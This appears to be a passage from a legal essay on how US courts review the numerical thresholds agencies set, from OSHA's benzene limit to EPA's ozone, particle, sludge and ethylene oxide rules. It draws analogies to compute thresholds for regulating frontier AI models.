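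The Supreme Court ruled against OSHA by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), with no majority opinion. Justice Stevens wrote for a plurality that a safe workplace is not necessarily a risk-free one, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to show that the existing limit of 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk before it could lower that limit. OSHA had made no such finding, so the plurality did not decide whether the evidence could have supported a limit of 1 ppm.

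Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapors is. The second risk is a million times larger than the first. Stevens left the agency to decide where the line falls between them, as a judgment based largely on policy, and denied that he was imposing "a mathematical straitjacket". The online casebook H2O notes that OSHA tried to make all its later regulations conform to the plurality's language. The agency came to treat one death per thousand workers over a working lifetime as clearly significant.

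OSHA might have passed this test with its opponents' figures. An industry witness had estimated that the existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000. This is half the risk in the gasoline example, and many of those workers breathed far less than the permitted 10 ppm. OSHA rejected the estimate, partly because it thought the exposure data too poor and partly because it believed that any increase in risk obliged it to act. (It eventually made the missing finding and brought back the 1 ppm limit in 1987.)

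Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought that the plurality had invented the requirement of a significant risk and that Congress had told the Secretary to protect workers even when scientists could not measure the danger. He argued that requiring OSHA to quantify such a risk would force it to wait for deaths or "deceive the public" with a finding based on inadequate evidence. He also argued that no set of facts can settle whether a risk is tolerable. The plurality agreed with that point but replied that OSHA had not even tried to estimate the risk. Justice Powell took a position between them. He would have accepted a finding based on expert opinion if no reasonable numerical estimate was possible, but he thought OSHA had failed to support even that kind of finding. He would also have required a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits.

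The plurality had the better answer on these facts, because an estimate was available. Marshall's objection is stronger where nobody has a dose-response curve, as with the chance that a new AI model helps someone build a weapon. Still, if a statute covered AI models that pose a serious risk, the agency could not repeat OSHA's mistake by reasoning that no model is provably safe and then setting the lowest threshold that developers can afford. To permit that reasoning, Congress would have to put the burden of proving safety on the developer, as it has done for some toxic substances.

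### How much Congress can hand over

Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against OSHA under the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that Congress may not give its legislative power to an agency. He thought the word "feasible" gave the Secretary no guidance on where to draw the line between absolute safety and none, and that Congress should have made such an important choice itself. The usual test is lenient, requiring only that the statute contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. According to *Legal Considerations*, the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935.

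The D.C. Circuit came close to reviving it in *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (1999). EPA had set an ozone limit of 0.08 ppm, averaged over eight hours, under a clause of the Clean Air Act that calls for standards "requisite to protect the public health". The agency assumed that ozone might do some harm at any level above zero. Two of the three judges accepted that EPA had considered sensible factors, such as the severity of the health effects and the number of people affected. But they found no principle in its reasoning for deciding how much harm was too much, so EPA could have defended any figure from zero up to just below the concentrations in London's killer fogs. The court sent the standard back so that EPA could supply its own principle. Judge Tatel dissented.

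The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Scalia rejected the lower court's remedy because, if Congress had given away too much power, EPA could not fix the problem by promising to use only part of it. He read "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary, and held that this gave EPA enough guidance. Congress did not have to supply a formula for how much harm is too much. He added that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. It could let EPA define "country elevators", a type of grain store, without any direction, but it had to give substantial guidance on air standards that affect the whole economy. EPA still had to justify the ozone figure on ordinary grounds.

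Several justices have since wanted a stricter test. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. The Court declined, by six votes to three, to adopt a similar test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission charges telecommunications companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate or maximum and required only that the funding be "sufficient". The challengers said that a statute raising money this way needed a numerical limit.

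Justice Kagan replied for the majority that "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum, because the commission could not collect more than the program needed. A numerical cap, by contrast, could be so high that it restrained nobody. Her argument helps any agency that sets a number under a qualitative standard. A statute that required an agency to define "frontier model" without giving a purpose or criteria would carry some risk, especially if the definition triggered heavy duties. Requiring the threshold to be sufficient to identify models that pose a serious risk to public safety would probably be enough.

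The major questions doctrine gives challengers another argument when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that EPA needed clear authorization from Congress to set emission limits that would move electricity generation away from coal. The Clean Air Act told the agency to find the "best system of emission reduction", which the majority thought too vague to authorize such a large change. The doctrine most threatens agencies that claim a new power under an old statute. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reporting on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That reporting duty might have survived a challenge, but a court would probably have required clearer authorization for the government to license training runs under the Act. A new statute that expressly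 told an agency to set a compute threshold would largely answer the objection.

### Texas's ozone plan

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had to apply *Loper Bright* to a numeric cutoff that is not in the statute. The Clean Air Act requires each state to stop emissions in amounts that "contribute significantly" to another state's failure to meet an air standard. After EPA lowered the ozone standard to 70 parts per billion (ppb) in 2015, Texas submitted a plan that proposed no further cuts to help other states. EPA rejected it in 2023. The agency had first asked whether a state contributed at least 1 percent of the standard, or 0.7 ppb, to the ozone at an out-of-state monitoring site with an ozone problem. It ignored smaller contributions and considered air quality and cost before deciding whether larger ones were significant.

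Texas argued that EPA in practice presumed any contribution above 1 percent to be significant. Industry groups added that EPA had claimed to be "empowered to interpret" the statutory phrase, a power that *Loper Bright* gives to courts. The Supreme Court had described the cutoff as EPA's interpretation in *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation* (2014), although nobody had challenged it there. An agency that calls its number an interpretation is more open to this challenge, so it does better to cite the clause that gives it discretion and call the number a use of that discretion.

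In March 2025, the Fifth Circuit ruled for EPA against Texas without deciding how *Loper Bright* applied. It withdrew that opinion on March 9, 2026 and issued a new one, published on FindLaw as *State of Texas v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The judges treated the meaning of the provision as a question of law. They followed the Supreme Court's 2014 reading, under which EPA may not demand larger cuts than other states need in order to meet the standard, must avoid demanding too little, and has some leeway between the two. They read "amounts" as suggesting a measurable quantity that EPA would have to reassess as conditions changed, and concluded that Congress had delegated that assessment to the agency.

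The significance of Texas's pollution was a different matter. Texas had also used 1 percent to screen its contributions, and its own model showed 16 sites in Arizona, California and Colorado at or above that level. It then asked whether there was a "persistent and consistent pattern" of contribution on several days with high ozone. The judges noted that this test is not in the statute either and that Texas never said how many days it meant. Much of the dispute was about method. Texas averaged its contribution over every day with projected ozone above 70 ppb, while EPA used only the five to ten worst days, which made Texas's contribution look larger. The court called such choices "highly technical, fact- and policy-laden determinations" and said judges should review them deferentially.

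EPA still lost, and the judges set aside its rejection of the Texas plan for two reasons. In January 2026 EPA had proposed a cutoff of 1 ppb and asked for comments on alternatives as high as 5 percent of the standard, or 3.5 ppb. Its notice also suggested that it had relied heavily on modeling published after Texas submitted its plan. The judges expressly gave no opinion on whether the 1 percent cutoff was lawful or reasonable. Since they did not need their division between law and technical judgment to reach this result, a later court may not feel bound by that division.

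## Explaining why this number and not another

When Congress lets an agency choose a threshold, the agency must still explain what the evidence showed and how it got from that evidence to the number.

### The *State Farm* test

The usual test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with some 1982 models. By 1981 the carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent of their cars, mostly of a kind that people could detach and leave detached. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration decided that it could no longer predict much benefit and cancelled the requirement. All nine justices found this arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Five of them also thought it had dismissed detachable belts too quickly.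 A detachable automatic belt stays fastened unless someone undoes it, so it can protect people who would forget to fasten an ordinary belt.

The Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect its findings to its choice. An agency's action is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse an agency from explaining its decision. The agency must explain the evidence it has, rather than simply recite the words "substantial uncertainty."

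An agency that has to defend a number can turn this into five steps:

1. Show the range of figures that the evidence supports.
2. Say why the threshold is not lower.
3. Say why it is not higher.
4. Give the policy reason for choosing this point within the range.
5. Answer the serious comments, meaning those that would call for a different rule if they were right.

Judges are most lenient when the explanation depends on statistics or modeling. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* argues that an agency should have to earn this leniency by showing that it still employs relevant experts and consulted them. It cites EPA's July 2025 announcement that it was losing more than 3,700 employees, almost 23 percent of its staff. Courts have seldom examined staffing, but a challenger could raise the same objection against a new AI office with few engineers.

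### Only the reasons given at the time

A court judges an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time. Lawyers call this the *Chenery* rule, after two Supreme Court decisions in the same dispute. The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the company was reorganizing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange these shares for stock in the new company, because it thought that court decisions on the duties of managers forbade the exchange. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not forbid it. The SEC's lawyers offered other reasons, drawn from the agency's experience with reorganizations, but the Court would not consider them because the agency had not relied on them. The SEC then reissued the order with the new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

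The rule matters a great deal for numbers because it is easy to think of a good reason for a figure afterwards. If an agency copied 10^26 operations from an earlier order and said nothing more, its lawyers could not defend the figure in court by arguing that models become useful to weapon makers at that point.

The D.C. Circuit recently questioned how far the *Chenery* rule extends. *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) concerned a 2020 EPA rule on when the owner of a power plant or factory needs a permit to modify it. EPA wrote the rule while courts still deferred to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The challengers argued that because EPA had relied on the statute's ambiguity, the court could not uphold the rule on the ground that it matched the statute's best meaning. Judge Henderson replied that there was "reason to think" *Chenery* no longer applies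 to a pure question of statutory interpretation. She left the point undecided because EPA had also called its reading the best one and would clearly have issued the rule on that ground alone.

*Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), a commentary from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, lists other judges who have noticed the same tension. One held that *Chenery* does not limit the arguments a court may consider about what a statute means. This follows naturally from *Loper Bright*, but it would not help an agency that picked a number within its discretion, because that choice has no single correct answer. The Department of Energy might therefore be free to offer new arguments that a 3-horsepower motor is "small", while EPA would still have to defend a pollution limit with its original reasons.

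An agency can protect itself by giving more than one reason for its number and stating that each alone would justify it. If a court rejects one reason, it can uphold the number on another, provided it is clear that the agency would have made the same choice on that basis alone.

### The line-drawing principle and sewage sludge

Under the line-drawing principle, an agency need not prove that its exact figure is the best one if the figure lies within a reasonable range. The D.C. Circuit applied the principle and recognized limits to it in *Leather Industries of America v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), which concerned sewage sludge. Sludge can contain toxic metals, and treatment plants sell it as fertilizer or spread it on land. EPA classified sites that receive repeated heavy applications as disposal sites, even though crops grow on some of them. The boundary was a matter of degree,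 and EPA's reasons for it were not entirely clear. Judge Wald let the boundary stand because it did not look irrational and the only harm the challengers alleged was bad publicity.

She was less forgiving about EPA's limits on metals. Congress had told the agency to protect health and the environment from "reasonably anticipated adverse effects". EPA modeled 14 routes by which metals in sludge might do harm and worked out how much of each metal a hectare of land could safely hold. To convert this into a limit on the sludge itself, it assumed that people would spread 10 metric tons on each hectare every year for 100 years. A hectare could safely hold 41 kilograms of arsenic, which gave:

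41 kg of arsenic ÷ 1,000 metric tons of sludge = 41 mg per kg of sludge

EPA also surveyed sewage plants and found the 99th-percentile concentration of each metal in the samples. Sludge counted as "clean" and was exempt from further controls only if it met the stricter of the two figures for every metal.

For chromium and selenium, the survey figure was the stricter one, and the court sent it back because it reflected what sludge contained rather than what was dangerous. Expert reviewers had already criticized an earlier version, based on the 98th percentile, as having "no technical merit". EPA called the survey figures a margin of safety, but Wald held that a margin of safety must itself rest on an analysis of risk. She also rejected the agency's argument that it deserved more leeway because nobody had to produce clean sludge, since sludge that missed the limits faced considerable extra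 regulation. An AI agency that exempted models below some threshold from most of its rules could expect a court to reject the same argument.

EPA set a separate limit of 3,000 kilograms of chromium per hectare to protect crops. It chose that figure because it was the highest level its field studies had tested. None of the studies had found a danger at or below that level, and corn grown in soil with more chromium tended to absorb less of it. Wald wrote that EPA could err on the side of protection but could not engage in "sheer guesswork". A compute threshold would be open to the same criticism if an agency set it at the size of the largest existing model merely because it had no data on larger ones.

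The other two problems were assumptions that did not fit some of the people they affected. The arsenic limit assumed that users spread 10 metric tons of sludge per hectare a year, but users of heat-dried sludge usually spread 2 or 3. At 3 tons a year for a century, the same calculation gives a limit of about 137 milligrams per kilogram, more than three times what EPA allowed. The selenium limit assumed that a small child would eat sludge every day for up to five years, and EPA applied it to highway medians as well as parks. An agency may accept a rough fit to keep a rule simple, but EPA had the data to do better and did not explain why it ignored them.

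### Fine particles at 15 micrograms

The same principle applies to the individual numbers in EPA's air-quality standards. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set a primary standard that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety, and a secondary standard that protects public welfare, which includes crops, wildlife and visibility. A panel of outside scientists, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, recommends revisions. EPA may reject the panel's advice but must explain any important departure from it.

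In 1997 EPA set its first standards for fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometers across and come from engines, power plants and fires. The Supreme Court rejected a nondelegation challenge to these standards and the ozone standard, but the D.C. Circuit still had to decide whether EPA had chosen the numbers reasonably. It upheld them in *American Trucking Associations v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), in an opinion by Judge Tatel.

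EPA had proposed an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic meter of air and asked for comments on figures from 12 to 20. In the studies that found a statistically significant link between particles and illness or death, average concentrations were between 16 and 21 micrograms. In those with nearly significant results, they were between 11 and 30. EPA gave the most weight to the first group and set the limit just below their range. It rejected a lower figure because the evidence of harm there was highly uncertain. A limit of 20 would have been hard to justify given the significant effects at 16. Most of the scientific panel had wanted more protection than the old standards gave, and the new limit provided it.

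Industry groups objected that EPA had never identified a safe level before adding a margin of safety. The judges answered that it did not have to, because if EPA had to measure every risk first, it would have to leave dangerous pollutants unregulated until it understood them completely. They did require EPA to describe in words the standard it was applying.

In 2006 EPA reviewed the annual limit and kept it at 15. This time its staff and scientific advisers had recommended 13 to 14, as Legal Planet's *Another Posthumous Loss for the Bush EPA* (2009) reported. The D.C. Circuit sent the limit back to EPA in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009). EPA had not adequately explained why 15 was low enough, given the risks of short-term exposure and the evidence that long-term exposure causes illness, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's summary,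 *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA*. In 1997 EPA had used the annual limit to protect against both kinds of exposure. In 2006 it based the annual limit on long-term studies alone and relied on a stricter daily limit to protect against short-term exposure. It did not give the judges a good answer to its advisers' view that the annual limit should still protect against both.

The same limit therefore passed review in 2002 and failed in 2009, because EPA did not explain why it should not be lower or answer its most important critics. The court did not say that 15 was too high, so EPA could in principle have kept it with a better explanation. EPA has since lowered the limit twice, to 12 and then to 9, and the D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected the arguments against the second cut, according to *A Trump Rollback Hits a Roadblock*.

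### Ozone at 0.08 and 0.075 parts per million

The 2002 decision also upheld the eight-hour ozone limit of 0.08 ppm. EPA's scientific advisers had disagreed about the right figure, but none supported going below 0.08. No laboratory study had yet tested people at lower concentrations, and a limit of 0.07 would have been closer to levels that sometimes occur naturally. The court found these reasons sufficient to explain why EPA had not set a lower limit.

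EPA had not considered whether ground-level ozone, which blocks some ultraviolet light, protects people. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit told the agency to do so. EPA concluded in 2003 that the effect on public health would probably be very small, and it kept the limit at 0.08.

By 2008, EPA had new evidence from two studies by William Adams, each of which tested the breathing of 30 healthy volunteers at ozone levels of 0.08 and 0.06 ppm. EPA lowered the limit to 0.075 ppm. Mississippi and several industry groups sued because they thought the new limit was too strict, while other states and environmental groups thought it too lax. The D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges in *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013).

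Mississippi argued that only one number at a time could meet the Supreme Court's definition of the standard as neither higher nor lower than necessary, so EPA had to show what was wrong with the old one. The judges thought this assumed a certainty that the science did not support, and they saw no reason to presume that the old number had been right. EPA only had to show that 0.08 no longer protected the public adequately, and it had strong evidence that this concentration harmed healthy adults. Because people with asthma react more severely, the agency wanted a limit "appreciably below" 0.08.

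The other side's argument was harder for EPA to answer, because the agency's advisers supported it. All 23 scientists on the ozone panel had recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070. Some of Adams's volunteers had lost at least 10 percent of their lung function at 0.06, a loss that EPA considers harmful for people with asthma. But no more than six of the 30 had lost that much, and one adviser had called the number of data points "pitiful". EPA also had more than 250 studies of whole populations, some of which linked ozone to illness well below 0.075. EPA replied that at those levels it could not separate ozone's effects from those of other pollutants. It concluded that cuts below 0.075 became less likely to improve health and more likely to go beyond what was needed.

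The judges uneasily accepted EPA's choice of 0.075 as a policy judgment. EPA had written in general terms about growing uncertainty below 0.075 but had said nothing specific about 0.070, the top of the panel's range. The judges would have found that explanation unacceptable if the panel had reached a scientific conclusion that 0.070 was likely to cause harm. But the panel had not said whether its range reflected a finding of harm or a preference for more protection, and the court deferred to EPA on how much protection to require. Advisers who want an agency to take their number seriously should therefore state their scientific findings separately from their view of how much protection people deserve.

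EPA lost on the secondary standard, which protects plants. Its staff and nearly all the advisers had recommended measuring ozone over a whole growing season, because damage to plants accumulates. The staff suggested a limit between 7 and 21 ppm-hours, a unit that combines concentration and time, and the advisers wanted no more than 15. EPA instead reused the eight-hour limit of 0.075 ppm, explaining that almost every county that met it would also meet a seasonal limit of 21 ppm-hours.

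The judges found two faults in that comparison. EPA had never decided that 21 was the right amount of protection for plants, so matching it didn't show that the eight-hour limit protected them enough. It had also ignored the stricter figures in the recommended range, many of which would have protected plants better than that limit. EPA had made a similar mistake in 2006 with a particle standard meant to protect visibility, which the court sent back in *American Farm Bureau*. An agency can reuse a number from one rule in another only after deciding what the second rule needs to achieve.

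### Deciding by several factors

An agency can also weigh several factors case by case instead of setting a single cutoff. EPA did this when it decided which counties contributed to violations of the annual particle limit in nearby areas. It presumed that every county in a metropolitan area contributed if any part of the area broke the limit. It then tested this presumption against nine factors, including emissions, population, commuting, weather and geography.

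EPA measured the local contribution by subtracting the particle concentration at an upwind rural monitor from the concentration in the city. It broke the remainder down by type of particle and scored each county on its emissions of the types that contributed to it. If all of a city's local pollution were carbon, for example, a county that emitted no carbon would probably not be responsible.

In *Catawba County v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit upheld all but one of EPA's 225 designations of whole or partial counties. The exception was Rockland County, New York, whose designation EPA had not adequately explained. The court held that an agency may use a test without a definite threshold, provided it defines and explains its criteria. EPA had given its findings on each factor for every metropolitan area. It also took its own test seriously, since the final boundary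 matched the metropolitan area in only seven of 39 cases.

This method is suitable when no single measurement captures what the law is meant to address, and it would let an agency designate a dangerous AI model that had used little compute. But it takes far more work than applying a number, because the agency has to treat similar cases alike and explain each result. Developers would also find it harder to predict whether a planned model would be designated.

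### The comment EPA did not answer

An agency can explain its number well and still lose in court because it failed to answer a comment. In 2023, EPA rejected the ozone plans of more than 20 states, including Texas. It then issued a single federal plan for 23 states, with emission limits for power plants and other industries. EPA compared the cost of pollution controls with the improvement in air quality downwind, and set the limits at the point where further spending would achieve much less.

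Courts soon suspended EPA's rejection of 12 states' own plans, so the federal plan could not apply there. Those states accounted for more than 70 percent of the emissions that EPA had meant to address. Some commenters had warned that EPA would need a new analysis if states dropped out. EPA included a severability clause in the final rule, under which the plan would continue to apply to the remaining states, but it did not explain why the same limits would still make sense for them.

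In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend the plan while the litigation continued. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the challengers would probably succeed because EPA had ignored an important aspect of the problem. The severability clause showed that EPA wanted the plan to survive, but it contained no reason for keeping the limits unchanged.

Justice Barrett, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson, thought nobody had raised the objection clearly enough during the comment period. She also doubted the number of states mattered, because EPA had used national data to work out what each industry could afford. If so, the limit for a cement kiln in Ohio would be the same whether or not the plan covered Texas. Finally, she noted that the Clean Air Act lets a court overturn a rule for a procedural error only if the rule would probably have been significantly different without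 the error. The majority replied that the missing explanation made the rule arbitrary and was not merely a procedural error.

Barrett's account of how EPA had set the limits was persuasive, and the decision was only preliminary. But the challengers needed just one gap in EPA's explanation, and EPA could probably have closed it with a paragraph saying that its limits did not depend on how many states took part. An agency that based a compute threshold on the number of developers it expected to regulate would need to say what should happen to the threshold if a court exempted half of them.

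## Relying on predictions that science cannot yet confirm

EPA had many health studies to explain when it set its limits for ozone and fine particles, but other agency numbers depend on predictions that nobody can check in time, such as whether buried nuclear waste will stay in place for 250,000 years. Government lawyers defending such a number usually quote *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), where the Supreme Court said that a court reviewing predictions "at the frontiers of science" must generally be "at its most deferential". The Court also gave specific reasons for deferring, and agencies without similar reasons have lost.

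### The zero in Table S-3

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of a major project before approving it. For a nuclear reactor, these include the effects of producing its fuel and disposing of its waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not want its licensing boards to study these effects again for every reactor, so it published a table of standard figures for one reactor's share of the land, water and radioactive releases involved. The boards put the table, called Table S-3, into each plant's impact statement and used it when weighing the plant's costs and benefits.

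One line of the table covered the most dangerous waste, of which each reactor would produce 11 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) a year. The table assumed that none of this waste would escape once the NRC's hypothetical repository, deep in a bed of salt, had closed. The boards had to accept this zero-release assumption, so they could not count the risk of a leak against any reactor. McChesney (1983) reports in *Vermont Yankee Revisited* that some 90 operating licenses and construction permits issued since 1974 depended on the rule.

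The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the table. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the group in an opinion by Judge Bazelon. The NRC agreed with studies that found substantial uncertainty about whether anyone could build a working repository. Bazelon thought it plainly wrong to count an uncertain risk as zero. He accepted that the NRC could study waste in one general proceeding, but he said the risks it found there had to affect the decision to license a reactor, and the table prevented that.

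The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this ruling. Justice O'Connor first noted that the boards used the table only to evaluate single reactors, not to choose a disposal method or a site for the repository. The NRC had also disclosed the uncertainty in its statements and staff reports. It had concluded that a release was improbable and that the remaining doubt was too small to change any individual licensing decision.

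Other figures in the table were deliberately pessimistic. The NRC assumed that the waste canisters would corrode before the repository closed, and that all the volatile material in the fuel would escape. It could therefore argue that the table as a whole overstated the environmental harm even if the zero-release figure was somewhat too low. O'Connor called the zero-release assumption "a policy judgment concerning one line in a conservative Table".

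Her sentence about deference did not replace these reasons. She still asked whether the NRC had considered the relevant factors and connected the facts to its choice. An agency relies on only part of the opinion if it quotes that sentence to defend a cutoff that alone decides who must obey a law.

The Court's argument from limited purpose was its weakest, because if a later proceeding found that no site was safe, the licensed reactors would already have produced their waste. Bazelon had also mentioned the risk that waste would have to stay at the plants while the country waited for a repository. More than 40 years later, the United States still has no permanent repository for commercial reactor waste, and most of it remains at the plants.

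### From nuclear waste to a railroad in Utah

The Court cited this principle again in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), a case about a dam. Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, notes that the justices still carefully reviewed the scientific studies and the Army Corps of Engineers' reasoning. When she wrote, the Court had not cited the principle since *Marsh*, although lower courts continued to cite it.

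The Supreme Court revived the phrase "most deferential" in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The D.C. Circuit found the Board's environmental impact statement, which ran to more than 3,600 pages, inadequate because the Board had not analyzed the effects of drilling more oil in Utah and refining it on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and contents of an impact statement. He applied "most deferential" to an agency's speculative, predictive and scientific assessments in general, and to its decisions about what is significant or feasible.

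That is broader than *Baltimore Gas*, and Glicksman (2025) remarks in the subtitle of *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that sweeping deference had suddenly become a "bedrock principle." Bendisz (2026) observes that the decision at first seems hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*. The usual answer is that *Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, while *Seven County* concerns facts and predictions. But according to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), the majority at one point also deferred to the Board's view of its own legal authority. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result without deference. They reasoned that the Board could not lawfully reject a railroad because of the oil it would carry, so it did not need to study the oil's effects further.

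The decision helps an agency that sets a binding threshold less than its language suggests. NEPA requires agencies to produce a report but does not dictate what they do afterwards. A threshold imposes duties, and the statute that authorizes it usually tells the agency what to achieve. Columbia Law School argues that if a gap in the analysis also breaches the agency's duties under such a statute, courts should apply the ordinary level of deference. Kavanaugh himself said the case was "not close", and he required agencies to stay within a "zone of reasonableness".

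### The risk value for ethylene oxide

Judge Garcia's opinion in *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) is a better guide for someone defending a number. In that case, the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's estimate of the cancer risk from ethylene oxide, a gas that chemical plants use to make antifreeze, plastics and adhesives. EPA multiplied nearby residents' exposure by an estimate of the cancer risk added by each unit of exposure. It concluded that the most exposed people faced four times the lifetime risk it generally considers acceptable, and in 2020 it tightened the emission limits.

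EPA had spent 18 years on this value, with two rounds of public comment and reviews by its outside Science Advisory Board. Texas's environmental agency then produced a model that put the risk about 3,000 times lower. EPA usually treats a lifetime risk of about 1 in 10,000 as the most it can accept. The rival estimates for the most exposed people were therefore roughly:

EPA: 4 × (1 in 10,000) = 1 in 2,500

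Texas: (1 in 2,500) ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 7.5 million

If Texas was right, EPA had no reason to tighten the limits on account of ethylene oxide.

The dispute was largely about the shape of the curve relating exposure to cancer risk. A federal study of workers who sterilized equipment with the gas had found more lymphoid and breast cancer among those with higher exposures. People living near the plants breathed much less of it, so EPA needed a model to estimate risk at low doses. It chose a two-piece linear spline, two straight lines joined at a point called the knot. In EPA's spline for lymphoid cancer, risk rose steeply at low exposures and more slowly after the knot. Texas used a single line with a shallow slope.

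EPA had calculated two statistics for how well each candidate model fit the data. Those statistics measure the fit over all exposures, so EPA also plotted the models with good scores against averages of the 17,000 data points and looked for the best match at low exposures. Industry challengers called this "simply eyeballing" the data. They also argued that EPA had counted only two estimated parameters in its spline when the position of the knot was a third. The count matters because such statistics commonly penalize a model for each parameter it adds. EPA explained why it had counted two and added that counting three would not have changed its choice.

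Texas also ran a "reality check", using EPA's model to predict how many of the sterilizer workers would die of lymphoid cancer, and got far more deaths than had occurred. EPA replied that people with jobs tend to be healthier than the general population, which includes people too ill to work, so the prediction should have started from a lower baseline. Texas had adjusted for this by 15 to 16 percent, but EPA concluded from the data that the adjustment should have been 22 to 28 percent. The challengers did not address that difference in their briefs.

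Garcia quoted earlier decisions that give EPA an "extreme degree of deference" on scientific data, especially statistics and modeling. He spent most of the opinion going through EPA's answers to each objection, and noted that the challengers had not identified any issue from the rulemaking that EPA had left unanswered. EPA had reopened the rule in 2022 to take comments on the Texas model after its peer review. Garcia accepted that the Texas model might have advantages, but EPA only had to connect its evidence rationally to its choice.

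This kind of deference would also protect a weaker risk value if EPA adopted it with equal care. The agency has since proposed to rescind some of its 2024 ethylene oxide standards. Earthjustice's *Comments on EPA's Proposal to Repeal Public Health Regulations for Ethylene Oxide* argue that EPA has not adequately explained why it changed its position on the risk value.

### Predictions that courts rejected

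The 1970 Clean Air Act required carmakers to cut two pollutants by 90 percent for the 1975 model year. EPA could grant a year's delay if, among other things, the companies showed that effective technology was not available. EPA refused the delay in 1972. No test car had met the limits for the required 50,000 miles, so EPA adjusted the companies' test results for improvements it expected, such as gasoline with less lead, which damages catalytic converters. From the adjusted results, it predicted that most cars would pass. The National Academy of Sciences, whose advice Congress required, had concluded that the technology was not yet available.

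In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent back EPA's refusal to delay emission standards for new cars. Judge Leventhal objected that EPA had not explained its assumptions, had departed from the Academy's method and had not addressed the statistical reliability of its prediction. He reasoned that wrongly refusing a delay might force companies to stop making some models and lay off workers, while wrongly granting one would make new cars somewhat dirtier for a year. Because a wrong refusal would do more harm, the prediction behind it needed better support. EPA granted the delay two months later.

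The Consumer Product Safety Commission lost in a similar way. In 1982 it banned urea-formaldehyde foam, which contractors pumped into walls as insulation, from homes and schools. Rats that breathed about 14 parts per million of formaldehyde had developed nasal cancer. The Commission fed this result and measurements of the air in insulated homes into a computer model, which predicted up to 51 extra cancers per million residents. The Fifth Circuit struck down the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), two months before *Baltimore Gas*. The statute required substantial evidence for the ban, and the judges thought a single experiment with 240 rats at the high dose could not support so precise an estimate. They suggested that 20 fewer rats with cancer would have changed the estimate drastically.

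That criticism was poor science, because about 100 of the rats had developed tumors and 20 fewer would still have shown a very strong effect. The judges' criticism of the home data was stronger. Most of the air measurements came from houses whose occupants had complained, which probably made typical exposure look higher than it was. The Commission could have sampled homes at random.

An agency can also lose in court when it makes predictions outside its field. Hammond cites *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), in which the Bureau was deciding whether to lease more land to two Wyoming mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. The Bureau assumed that other mines would supply the same amount without the leases, so its decision would not affect carbon emissions. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several western states, gave the Bureau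 no extra deference because the economic expertise belonged to other agencies. The court found the assumption irrational, since less supply would raise the price of coal and lead power companies to burn less of it.

In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), the Endangered Species Act required the Service to decide, on the best available data, whether lobster fishing was likely to jeopardize the North Atlantic right whale. The Service lacked good data on how many whales lobster gear killed, so it deliberately made pessimistic assumptions that favored the whales. It cited legislative history to argue that endangered species should get the benefit of the doubt. The D.C. Circuit found no such presumption in the statute, which requires a judgment about what is likely, and wrote that a scientific consultant may not "pick whales over people". If the Service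 could not make a reasoned prediction, its own rules required it to disregard the effect.

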